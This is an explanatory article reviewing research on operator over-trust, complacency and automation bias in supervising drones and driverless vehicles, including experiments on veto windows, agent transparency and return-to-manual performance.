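# Over-trust in autonomous vehicles under remote control, and the use of timeouts, voice coordination and timers against it

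## Trust, over-trust and the remote operator's job

A remotely piloted vehicle is an aircraft or ground vehicle whose operator is not aboard, such as a military drone or a driverless taxi. The operator controls it directly, supervises it while software controls it, or switches between the two. Developers of both drones and taxis want one person to look after several vehicles, which only works if that person can leave most of them alone most of the time.

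Suppose an operator is supervising four drones on a search. One drifts off its route while the operator is studying the camera picture from another, and the operator takes a minute to notice. The operator may have trusted the drifting drone too much, or may have trusted it no more than it deserved but been unable to watch four screens at once. An onlooker could not tell which explanation was right, though they call for different remedies.

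*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes a laboratory experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants watched video from a drone and a ground robot, both on preplanned routes, and took control of the robot only to steer it round obstacles. They also had to report whenever the icon of a target they had already found jumped to a new place on the map. Half of the jumps came while the robot had stopped and its status bar was flashing, and the other half while participants were busy with the drone. Participants noticed few of the jumps, and fewest when the robot's stop drew their attention. Psychologists call this failure change blindness, and it can happen whether or not the operator trusts the automation.

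### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the steering to the software. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Other factors can intervene at each step, so trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

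Some authors use "reliance" more narrowly. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) use it to mean taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, and use "compliance" for doing what an alarm or recommendation calls for. Lee and See's wider sense of reliance includes both the operator who sits back because no alarm has sounded and the one who chooses automatic mode in the first place.

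Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust is trust above that level, and under-trust, which they call "distrust", is trust below it, so an operator who thinks very highly of a very reliable drone is not over-trusting it. They also require trust to have good resolution, meaning that it changes about as much as the machine's capability does, and to be specific, meaning that it attaches to the right function at the right time. For example, an operator might reasonably trust a drone to hold its route but not to recognise a target, or to hold its route in calm air but not in a gale.

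Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified how people use automation rather than how much they trust it. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and they name false alarms as a common cause. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Over-trust tends to cause misuse and under-trust tends to cause disuse, though both behaviours can have other causes.

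Chen and colleagues give the textbook rule for when an operator ought to step in:

Intervene if *P*(operator's decision is correct) > *P*(system's decision is correct).

The rule is simple but hard to follow, because the operator has to estimate both probabilities and people are poor judges of their own accuracy. It also ignores the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a missed fault destroys the vehicle and a needless check takes three seconds, checking is worthwhile even when the system is nearly always right.

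### What remote operators do

The most hands-on job is direct driving, or teleoperation, in which the operator steers, brakes and accelerates from a console. The industry calls this work the "dynamic driving task", which the glossary of the Law Commission of England and Wales (2026) defines as the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to operate a vehicle. Few driverless-car companies say they let remote staff drive. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven American companies, records that Tesla's remote staff may take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

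In waypoint control, the operator marks points on a map and the vehicle finds its own way between them. Supervision goes further and involves five roles, which Chen and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when needed and learning from the result. Over-trust does most of its harm during monitoring, because an operator who is not watching will not intervene.

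The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on their neglect time, meaning how long each can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues cite, participants could redirect up to 16 missiles before their performance dropped. Researchers at Coventry University studying remote monitoring of self-driving vehicles settled on five vehicles per person. The tasks differ too much to compare the figures directly, but the review finds that, generally, the more manual work each vehicle demands, the fewer one person can manage.

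In remote assistance, by contrast, the assistant gives the vehicle information or advice and the software goes on driving. One wrong answer can still matter, as an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. When the senator's office questioned the seven companies the following month, all of them assured it that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

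*System aspects for remote operation of vehicles*, from the British standards body BSI, also distinguishes remote monitoring, driving and assistance. *In use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation*, from the British transport research company TRL, notes that final authority may rest with the operator, the vehicle or both, depending on the design. This matters because an operator who believes the vehicle will reject a bad instruction has less reason to check the instruction.

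Distance makes all of these jobs harder. A driver in the seat hears a tyre burst, feels the brakes pull to one side and catches movement at the edge of vision. A remote operator gets these cues only if the designers provided sensors to detect them and a way to reproduce them at the console. The cues that do arrive are late. The companies that answered the senator's office gave average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. A car at 35 miles per hour covers about 4.7 metres in 300 milliseconds, and the operator's reply then takes time to travel back. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established the equivalent figure for remote assistance.

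### Three remedies

An autonomy timeout is one way to deal with an operator who has stopped checking on the vehicle. After a set time, the vehicle stops, holds its position or hands back control unless the operator renews its permission to continue. An inattentive operator therefore loses progress, but the vehicle does not keep travelling unwatched.

It is easy to mix this up with a veto window, since both put a clock on the operator. In a veto window the system announces an action and carries it out when the time is up, unless the operator objects. The ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce puts this arrangement at level 6, one step above a system that waits for approval. A silent operator gets opposite results from the two clocks:

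| Arrangement | What the operator has to do | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | Approve each action | The system does not act |
| Management by exception, with a veto window | Object before the time is up | The system acts |
| Autonomy timeout | Renew permission before it expires | The vehicle stops, holds or hands back control |

If an operator stays silent through over-trust or distraction, that silence counts as agreement under a veto window but as withdrawal under a timeout. Stopping has its own dangers for a car in a live traffic lane, and even more for an aircraft, which may have to circle until someone responds. Several driverless-car companies already use a similar safeguard, in which the car typically pulls over if it cannot reach its remote assistant in time. But a lost or slow connection triggers this safeguard, and an assistant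 who is connected but looking elsewhere would not.

Spoken coordination is the second remedy. Operators tell each other what their vehicles are doing, what they are about to do and who has control, so that one operator may notice what another has missed. Handovers are an obvious time to do this. In October 2009, an MQ-1B Predator drone crashed in Afghanistan just after one crew had passed its controls to another. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* attributes the crash to "channelized attention", a focus so narrow that it excludes the wider situation, among the pilots of both crews. Having more people involved did not prevent the crash, and we can only guess whether a better spoken exchange would have. Communication can also do harm, although speech at least leaves the eyes free. In a missile-control simulation that Chen and colleagues describe, instant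 messages distracted participants from their main task and left them less aware of the situation when they returned to it.

The third remedy is a clock on the operator's screen. A countdown timer shows how long remains before the system acts or control changes hands. An elapsed-time display shows how long a state has lasted, which helps because a car that has waited five seconds at a junction looks the same as one that has been stuck there for five minutes. Both work only if the operator looks at them. The ATSB (2025), Australia's transport safety investigator, examined a flight in which one pilot commanded a swarm of 500 drones and 427 ended up in the water. The wind was stronger than the aircraft could handle. The ground station's screen showed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know it was there, and the software could not alert the pilot when the wind passed the limit. A clock without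 an alarm could go unnoticed in the same way.

### Measuring trust, workload and safety

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. After each trial, participants use a numbered scale to rate statements such as "I can depend on the system." The method is easy to administer and measures the attitude directly, but a score taken at the end averages over the trial and cannot show whether trust fell when it should have.

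Researchers measure reliance by the operator's behaviour: the share of time they leave the vehicle in automatic mode, how often they intervene, and how often they accept a recommendation. These measures need context, because an operator who never intervenes may be over-relying on the vehicle or may have a vehicle that never needed help. Outsiders do not know how often remote staff intervene on public roads, because all seven companies declined to tell the senator's office.

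Workload is the demand that tasks place on the operator. The standard measure is NASA-TLX, a form on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Some studies instead record the share of time the operator is occupied. A lower workload can mean that the operator is checking the system less. In an experiment by Ruff and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, participants whose system needed their consent and was right 95 per cent of the time reported a higher workload than those whose system acted unless they objected, because they were double-checking it.

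Safety is the hardest of the four to measure. Collisions are rare, and an experiment of ordinary length may record none, so researchers plant faults or changes and count how many the operator misses. In one study of airline-style flight planning, also in the Army review, pilots noticed only about 30 per cent of the planted changes that should have made them revise their plan. Planted faults are more frequent than real ones, so people may watch more closely in the laboratory than on a quiet night shift.

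These measures can change independently, so a fall in reported trust does not by itself show a gain in safety. If operators already over-trusted the vehicle, the fall may bring their trust closer to the right level. Otherwise, it pushes them into under-trust, and they start overriding software that does the job better than they do. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, 84 per cent of participants tended to underuse a target-detection aid they knew to be superior, and made worse decisions as a result.

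Behaviour may also not match the trust score at all. Drnec and colleagues point to people who reported high trust but chose manual control, and to others who reported low trust but kept relying on a poor system, particularly when they were busy. Lee and See cite a more surprising result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993). People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. The questionnaire measures a general tendency rather than trust in one particular vehicle, but choosing people to monitor the system by their answers alone would have favoured the group that missed more failures.

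## Why operators stop checking

In research on automation, complacency means checking a system less often than its failure rate and the consequences of failure justify. It does not require a character flaw, although the everyday word suggests one, as did the definition NASA once used for coding aviation incidents: "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" (quoted in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). Volunteers with no particular reason to be self-satisfied also stop checking, sometimes within half an hour, under conditions that are ordinary for a remote operator.

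### Steady automation and competing tasks

Operators stop paying attention to automation that performs the same way for long enough. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, demonstrated this in two experiments with 40 people and a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Over four half-hour sessions, participants kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand. Software monitored the gauges for faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

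Parasuraman and colleagues had described what appears to be the first of these experiments a year earlier. It had 24 participants, and each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, in which the pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from its usual position. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the fault cleared after ten seconds.

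For the constant-reliability group, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of the participants and 9 for the other half. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

The variable and constant groups were equally good at spotting faults when they did everything by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first block. From then on, the variable group did better in every block. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80 per cent of the faults that the software missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The low detection rates in the questionnaire study by Singh and colleagues also came from people working with software of constant reliability.

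The researchers had predicted the gap from an idea of the psychologist Ellen Langer, "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device on first meeting it, and the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Software that got better and worse every ten minutes gave participants less chance to settle on a view. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the automatic fault detection. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but never as many as the variable group.

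In the constant group, participants who had to step in seven times per block did not perform significantly differently from those who had to step in twice. With 24 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives some reason to think that operators respond to whether a system's performance changes, and not only to how good it is.

All of this happened while participants had other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with the joystick and fuel tasks.

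The instructions probably contributed. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. A participant who neglected the gauges was partly doing as asked. But the variable group heard the same instructions, watched the gauges better and did no worse at the other two tasks, so the constant group could apparently have done the same.

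A person supervising several vehicles always has a competing task, so the finding probably carries over to remote operation, though the software in the study failed far more often than a working vehicle would. Even the better version missed two faults every ten minutes. The researchers suggested that complacency could still limit performance with automation that was at least 99 per cent reliable, but they did not test this. Drnec and colleagues report that most people will keep using automation, and benefit from it, if its errors are predictable and occur at a steady rate of up to about 30 per cent, so getting used to a steady level of failure is not always a mistake.

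### Watching for rare events

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants and aircraft flight decks, but its main argument applies to any automated system with a human supervisor. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider the operator unreliable. The operator is left with the rest, and much of that work is watching the automation and stepping in when it fails, which people do badly. The paper also warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it, so varying a vehicle's reliability on purpose would be an odd way to keep its operator alert.

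Bainbridge, citing laboratory work on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. This seems to conflict with what Parasuraman and colleagues found, which was that participants monitored gauges extremely well when they had nothing else to do. Those participants may have stayed attentive because the software left each of them two to seven faults to catch every ten minutes, whereas a remote operator may go entire shifts without one.

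Bainbridge's solution was an automatic audible alarm, though someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants had tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Drivers can get used to reminders in much the same way.

Even a fully alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. Designers install the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can, using more factors. The operator cannot repeat its calculations in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of a drone's motors is slowly losing power and the flight software drives the others harder to make up for it, the operator sees the drone hold its course until the software has no more power to add. Bainbridge advised that automatic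 systems should fail obviously, and should themselves monitor for unusual movements in what they control.

She described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or keep up the skills the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Overload and boredom both reduce checking, but they call for different changes to the job. Reducing the workload should help an operator who is too busy to look at the third vehicle, but it could make matters worse for one who is looking at the right screen and no longer absorbing it. The same operator may experience both during one shift.

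### Accepting what the machine recommends

Automation bias is accepting an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Unlike complacency, which concerns how often the operator looks, automation bias can affect someone who is looking straight at the recommendation. Drnec and colleagues suggest that it arises because people tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and agreeing takes less than working out the answer again. Researchers have looked for it in people supervising several simulated drones, and the US Army has studied it in a simulated convoy.

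*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the Army's experiments, in which each participant supervised three vehicles: a crewed ground vehicle that was nominally the participant's own, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. A software agent named RoboLeader planned the routes. The convoy followed a marked route through a simulated town, and icons on the map showed possible trouble ahead, such as fog, heavy traffic or an enemy threat. A commander sent messages reporting whether the trouble was real or had cleared. When the convoy neared one of these places, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant had to accept or reject it.

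Each of the three missions lasted about half an hour and included six suggestions, four right and two wrong. A participant who had kept up with the commander's messages had the information to reject the wrong ones. Keeping up was hard because a message arrived roughly every 30 seconds, and some were for other units. Participants also had to look for hostile figures in the vehicles' camera pictures and answer 18 questions per mission about what was going on.

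The researchers recruited 76 people for the first experiment and analysed the results of the 60 who completed it. Equipment faults accounted for nine of the losses, and three people fell asleep during their sessions. The researchers divided the 60 equally among three versions of RoboLeader and measured complacency by how many wrong suggestions each participant accepted, from 0 to 6.

| What RoboLeader told the participant | Participants | Average number of wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 |
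|---|---|---|
| A detour is recommended | 20 | 3.25 |
| A detour is recommended, and the reason | 20 | 1.14 |
| A detour is recommended, the reason, and how old the information is | 20 | 2.65 |

Participants who received no reason for a suggestion accepted more than half of the wrong ones, about as many as if they had tossed a coin. Giving the reason cut the number by almost two-thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of that improvement. Both differences were statistically significant. Individual results varied widely. Seventeen people accepted no wrong suggestions, and 15 of them were in the two groups that received reasons. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had received no reasons.

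A stated reason probably helped because it gave participants something specific to check. If RoboLeader recommends a detour because of fog, the operator can try to recall whether the commander reported that the fog had cleared. Without a stated reason, the operator has to work out which of several possible problems prompted the recommendation before looking for evidence against it. Wright and colleagues argue that an operator who has neither the agent's reasoning nor enough information about the surroundings has no reason to take part in the decision.

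The age of the information was harder to use. RoboLeader might report that its information was one, four or six hours old. That helps in judging whether fog is still there but does not settle it, so a participant might reasonably have been unsure what to do with it. The researchers had expected too much detail to overwhelm people and interpreted the result that way, but they also describe the extra information as ambiguous. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because no group received an equal amount of unambiguous detail.

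Time pressure does not explain the mistakes. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and all of them did. If they had not, the convoy would have stayed on its original route. Once they acknowledged, the simulation paused until they decided.

I would be more cautious about the word "complacent" here than about the numbers.

The experimenters told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, and in this experiment gave them no other information about it. Participants who accepted a needless detour were therefore giving up very little. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had not established whether people accept an agent's advice out of complacency or because they recognise that they know too little to overrule it.

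The second experiment gave participants information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions participants accepted, and individual differences mattered more. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, found across the two experiments that people with more information about the surroundings rejected more of the agent's recommendations, whether or not it gave reasons. Adding the age of the information again appeared to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster. Reasons did not raise overall workload in either experiment, so a designer can probably include them without overloading the operator, though they seem to help most when the operator has little other information.

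### Losing track of the situation

An operator who has stopped checking also loses the situation awareness needed to take over. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to follow. Drivers pick up much of this by driving, but someone who is watching has to make a separate effort to acquire it and has less reason to do so.

Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no such time to prepare and must act on minimal information. Skills also fade, so a formerly expert operator may handle the controls like a beginner when something has already gone wrong.

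Passive control affects some kinds of awareness more than others. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), which Wright and colleagues summarise, an intermediate level of automation helped people perceive what was happening but did not help them understand it. A remote operator could similarly see that a car has stopped without knowing why.

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation does more, workload falls and routine performance improves, but situation awareness gets worse, and so does performance when people take over after a failure ("return-to-manual performance"). This pattern is nicknamed the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

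*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants had to keep aircraft safely apart. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the participant decided whether to act. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both conditions, it handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six without warning.

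Participants whose software normally resolved the conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed, but were not significantly less likely to deal with them. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers nearly 190 metres in that time, though the delay in a driving task could be quite different.

The study also asked participants every three minutes to rate their trust, workload and fatigue from 1 to 10. Across both conditions, each one-point rise above a participant's own average trust multiplied the odds of catching a missed conflict by 1.36. If over-trust were the main problem, higher trust should have lowered those odds. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have reflected a better sense of what the software would and would not do, which would make it better calibrated as well as higher.

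A direct test found no evidence that the effect of trust on accuracy differed between the two levels of automation. When the researchers analysed the conditions separately, rising trust went with better accuracy where the software only highlighted aircraft, and had no detectable effect where it resolved conflicts itself. These separate results don't establish that the effects differ, because the difference between a statistically significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant.

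Griffiths and colleagues found in 2022 that when software resolved conflicts itself, people took longer to step in after their trust had risen, especially if they already trusted it more than most. The 2025 study did not reproduce this result, although it used the same higher level of automation and the same number of participants in that condition. Workload and fatigue were more consistent predictors in the 2025 study. When either rose above a participant's own average, the participant became less likely to catch a missed conflict. The 2022 study found no effect of workload, however, so it would be premature to build a system that adjusts itself to operators' ratings.

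Short spells of automation may do less harm. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people alternate between ten minutes with one of three tasks automated and ten minutes doing all three by hand, while six others had no automation. They found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control. The groups were small and the participants knew when control would come back to them, so the result is weak evidence about how operators would handle a sudden failure after several uneventful hours.

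### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were too quick to infer complacency from missed faults. An operator with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, and should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. Even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will therefore miss some faults. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

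A simple model shows what this involves. Suppose that each check costs *c*, because it takes attention away from other work. Faults arise at random at an average rate of *p* per minute, and each fault costs *L* for every minute that it goes unseen. An operator who checks every *T* minutes spends *c*/*T* per minute on checking. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unseen for *T*/2 minutes. The total is:

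Cost per minute = *c*/*T* + *pLT*/2

Waiting longer between checks reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*pL*))

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a check counts as a loss of 1 unit, faults arise at a rate of 0.001 per minute (about one every 17 hours), and an unseen fault counts as a loss of 500 units per minute. The best interval between checks is then 2 minutes. The table shows the results for operators who use the same formula but misjudge the fault rate.

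| Operator's belief about the fault rate | Minutes between checks | Cost of checking, per minute | Cost of unseen faults, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half the true rate | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| A tenth of the true rate | 6.3 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 1.74 |
| Ten times the true rate | 0.6 | 1.58 | 0.16 | 1.74 |

An operator who thinks faults are ten times rarer than they are waits 6.3 minutes between checks, which increases the total loss by about 74 per cent. Being wrong by a factor of two adds only about 6 per cent, so trust does not need to be perfectly calibrated. In this example, excessive distrust causes as much loss as excessive trust, but the loss is neglected work elsewhere, which an accident investigator would be unlikely to notice.

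The model can also explain some of what Parasuraman and colleagues observed without blaming the operators. Operators with other work give up more by checking, and if that loss quadruples, the best interval between checks doubles. An operator with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by checking and may as well watch continuously. A detection rate well below 100 per cent is also unsurprising, because faults on the gauges lasted ten seconds and a participant who glanced at each gauge every 20 seconds would have caught only about half of them.

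This explanation does not easily account for why constant reliability made people miss more. Overall, the constant group faced as many faults that the software missed per block as the variable group did, and checking took the same effort. It also doesn't explain why people facing seven such faults per block did no better than people facing two, even though they had good reason to look more often. Uncertainty about the software's reliability could itself be a reason to check, however, and the variable group had more of it. Settling the question would require a record of where participants looked. The Army researchers recorded eye movements, but used them to estimate workload.

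The formula assumes that losses build up steadily while a fault goes unseen. That may be true of a delivery robot stuck at a kerb, but a car heading for a pedestrian can do all its harm within seconds, so checking every two minutes would be useless. Bainbridge concluded that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

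The operator must also know the fault rate, and usually learns it by checking. In the gauge experiment, a missed fault cleared by itself after ten seconds, and the participant was not told about it. Some faults on real vehicles also clear without the operator, such as a brief drift out of lane that the software corrects. An operator who seldom checks will see few of these faults, and may conclude that they are rare and so have no reason to check more often.

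## Four simulated aircraft and a system that acts unless vetoed

An operator with several vehicles may not approve every routine action in time. Management by exception removes the wait for approval, because the system carries out each action unless the operator objects within a veto window. The operator must still catch the few actions that would be mistakes, and people tend to neglect this checking when a system usually works.

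Researchers at MIT tested a system that acts unless its operator vetoes the action. Each participant supervised four simulated armed drones. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that the version with a veto window performed best on several measures. However, its users destroyed more targets by mistake than users of two of the three less automated versions, which the paper attributes to complacency. Both findings are based on 12 people.

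### The task and the four versions

The drones had 19 targets to attack in 30 minutes. They flew themselves along routes planned in advance, while the participant kept the plan up to date and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. Each target had a 10-second slot for arming, followed by a 20-second slot for firing. A drone that missed its slot circled over the target until the participant sent it on.

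One screen showed a map of the drones, their routes, the targets and the areas where enemy weapons could hit the drones. The other held messages, the state of each drone and a panel meant to help with the schedule. Orders that changed the plan appeared in red in a chat box, with a sound. The plan could change because a new target appeared, headquarters cancelled an attack, or a drone broke down and had to return to base. Each participant did one session with 7 of these "replanning events" and one with 13. In the busier session, two or three sometimes arrived within a minute.

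The four versions differed only in the schedule panel and in what the software behind it could do. The researchers placed them on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978.

| Level | What the computer does | Version in the MIT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Passive |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
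| 4 | Suggests one option | Active |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves (management by consent) | |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time (management by exception) | Super-active |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | |
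| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | |

Participants with the manual version read arrival times and deadlines from a table. The passive version showed the same information as a coloured timeline of the next 15 minutes. The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested postponing particular attacks. In the super-active version, the software armed and fired the weapons. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline with the target's name, the action and a countdown in seconds. The participant could use the box to stop the action.

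In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a journal article on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell say that the versions only "roughly correspond" to these levels. The passive panel, for instance, just redraws information. More importantly, no version worked at level 5, so the experiment did not test management by consent.

The researchers assigned three people to each version. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or in officer training, and nine had some piloting experience. All had at least an hour and a half of training. In groups this small, one unusually good or bad participant can change a version's average a lot.

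### One decision under consent and under exception

Suppose headquarters cancels an attack while a drone is on its way to the target, and the operator is too busy rerouting another drone to read the message. Under management by consent, the drone arrives and the software displays a request for permission to fire. The operator doesn't answer, so the firing slot passes and the target survives. Under management by exception, the box counts down from 30 and the drone fires because the operator hasn't vetoed the attack.

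If headquarters had not cancelled the attack, the drone waiting for consent would not have attacked its target, while the drone with the veto window would have. So the better arrangement depends on how often the software's intended action is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Let *q* be the probability that the intended action is wrong, *W* the cost of carrying out a wrong action, and *M* the cost of leaving out a right one. Each time the operator fails to respond, the average cost is:

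Management by consent: (1 − *q*)*M*

Management by exception: *qW*

Management by exception is the better choice as long as *W*/*M* is below (1 − *q*)/*q*. If the software is right 92 per cent of the time, consent becomes better only when a wrong action does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a missed one.

This assumes that operators are equally likely to stay silent under both arrangements and that they decide correctly whenever they respond. Neither assumption is safe, and participants in the US Army's convoy experiment often approved wrong suggestions.

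### Why the veto version scored well

The MIT team scored each session out of 1,000. Destroying a target earned 45 points on average, with more for important or difficult targets, and destroying one after headquarters had cancelled the attack lost 45 points. In the formula, *W* and *M* were therefore about equal, so management by exception had the advantage as long as the software's intended action was right more than half the time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that in reality bombing the wrong target would probably be far worse than missing a target.

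The *p*-values in the table give the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the version had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

| Measure | Difference between versions | How the super-active version did |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score | *p* = 0.076 | Best |
| Total time drones spent waiting for attention | *p* = 0.018 | Shortest |
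| Situation awareness, overall | *p* = 0.112 | Best |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX form | *p* = 0.779 | Among the lowest |
| Time taken to answer questions in the chat box | *p* = 0.002 | Not significantly different from manual, the slowest |
| Targets destroyed by mistake | *p* = 0.878 | More than passive and active, fewer than manual |

In the quieter session, the four versions did not differ significantly in score. In the busier session, the super-active version scored higher than the active version, but not higher than the manual or passive versions.

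Some of its lead in waiting time follows directly from the design, because a drone kept circling if a participant forgot to fire, whereas the software fired on schedule. Participants' failure to realise that a drone needed attention accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. This kind of waiting did not differ significantly between versions overall, so automatic firing did not clearly reduce it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there will always be a limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. That is plausible, but every participant had four drones, so the experiment could not show where the limit lies.

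The situation awareness result has a similar weakness. Super-active users scored higher than the others on understanding the current situation, but no better on predicting what would happen next. The researchers attribute this to having fewer tasks and more time to look at the map. But observers based the score for understanding on how often participants left drones under fire in threat areas and how long drones circled at targets because the participant had not attended to them. Automatic firing shortens the circling whether or not the participant understands the situation. Cummings and Mitchell say this score came from questions in the chat box, but the fuller 2005 account says the team dropped those responses because the answers did not match the observers' ratings.

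Workload is harder to interpret. Participants rated the busier session as significantly more demanding with every version except manual. Their ratings did not differ significantly between versions, but the time they took to answer chat questions, a rough measure of spare attention, did. The researchers had expected super-active users to have the most spare attention, but these users took about as long to answer as manual users. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping track of actions one is not performing itself takes effort.

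Unexpectedly, the active version did worst in the busier session. Its users kept asking headquarters to postpone attacks. The simulation approved a request with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/450), where *t* is the number of seconds left before the deadline. That gives about 12 per cent with a minute left, 49 per cent with five minutes left and 86 per cent with fifteen. Participants knew only that earlier requests were more likely to succeed, and many kept trying until the last moment while other drones needed their attention.

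Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, blame the highlighting, which drew attention to distant clashes that might never happen and did not show how a postponement would affect the rest of the schedule. They redesigned the panel so that users could preview the effect of a request before sending it, and ran a second experiment. Across both experiments, users performed better with aids that gave local recommendations than with aids that gave global ones. The active version's failure is therefore evidence about one way of presenting advice, and provides little evidence about asking for the operator's consent.

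### How strong is the evidence of automation bias?

Across all 24 sessions, participants destroyed eight targets after headquarters had cancelled the attack, seven of them in the busier sessions. Super-active users made more of these mistakes than passive or active users. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the super-active users came to see firing as the computer's job and were reluctant to interfere, though they willingly changed the drones' routes, which they saw as their own job. Cummings and Mitchell say in their discussion that this "may be a case of automation bias", but they list automation bias as a finding in their conclusion.

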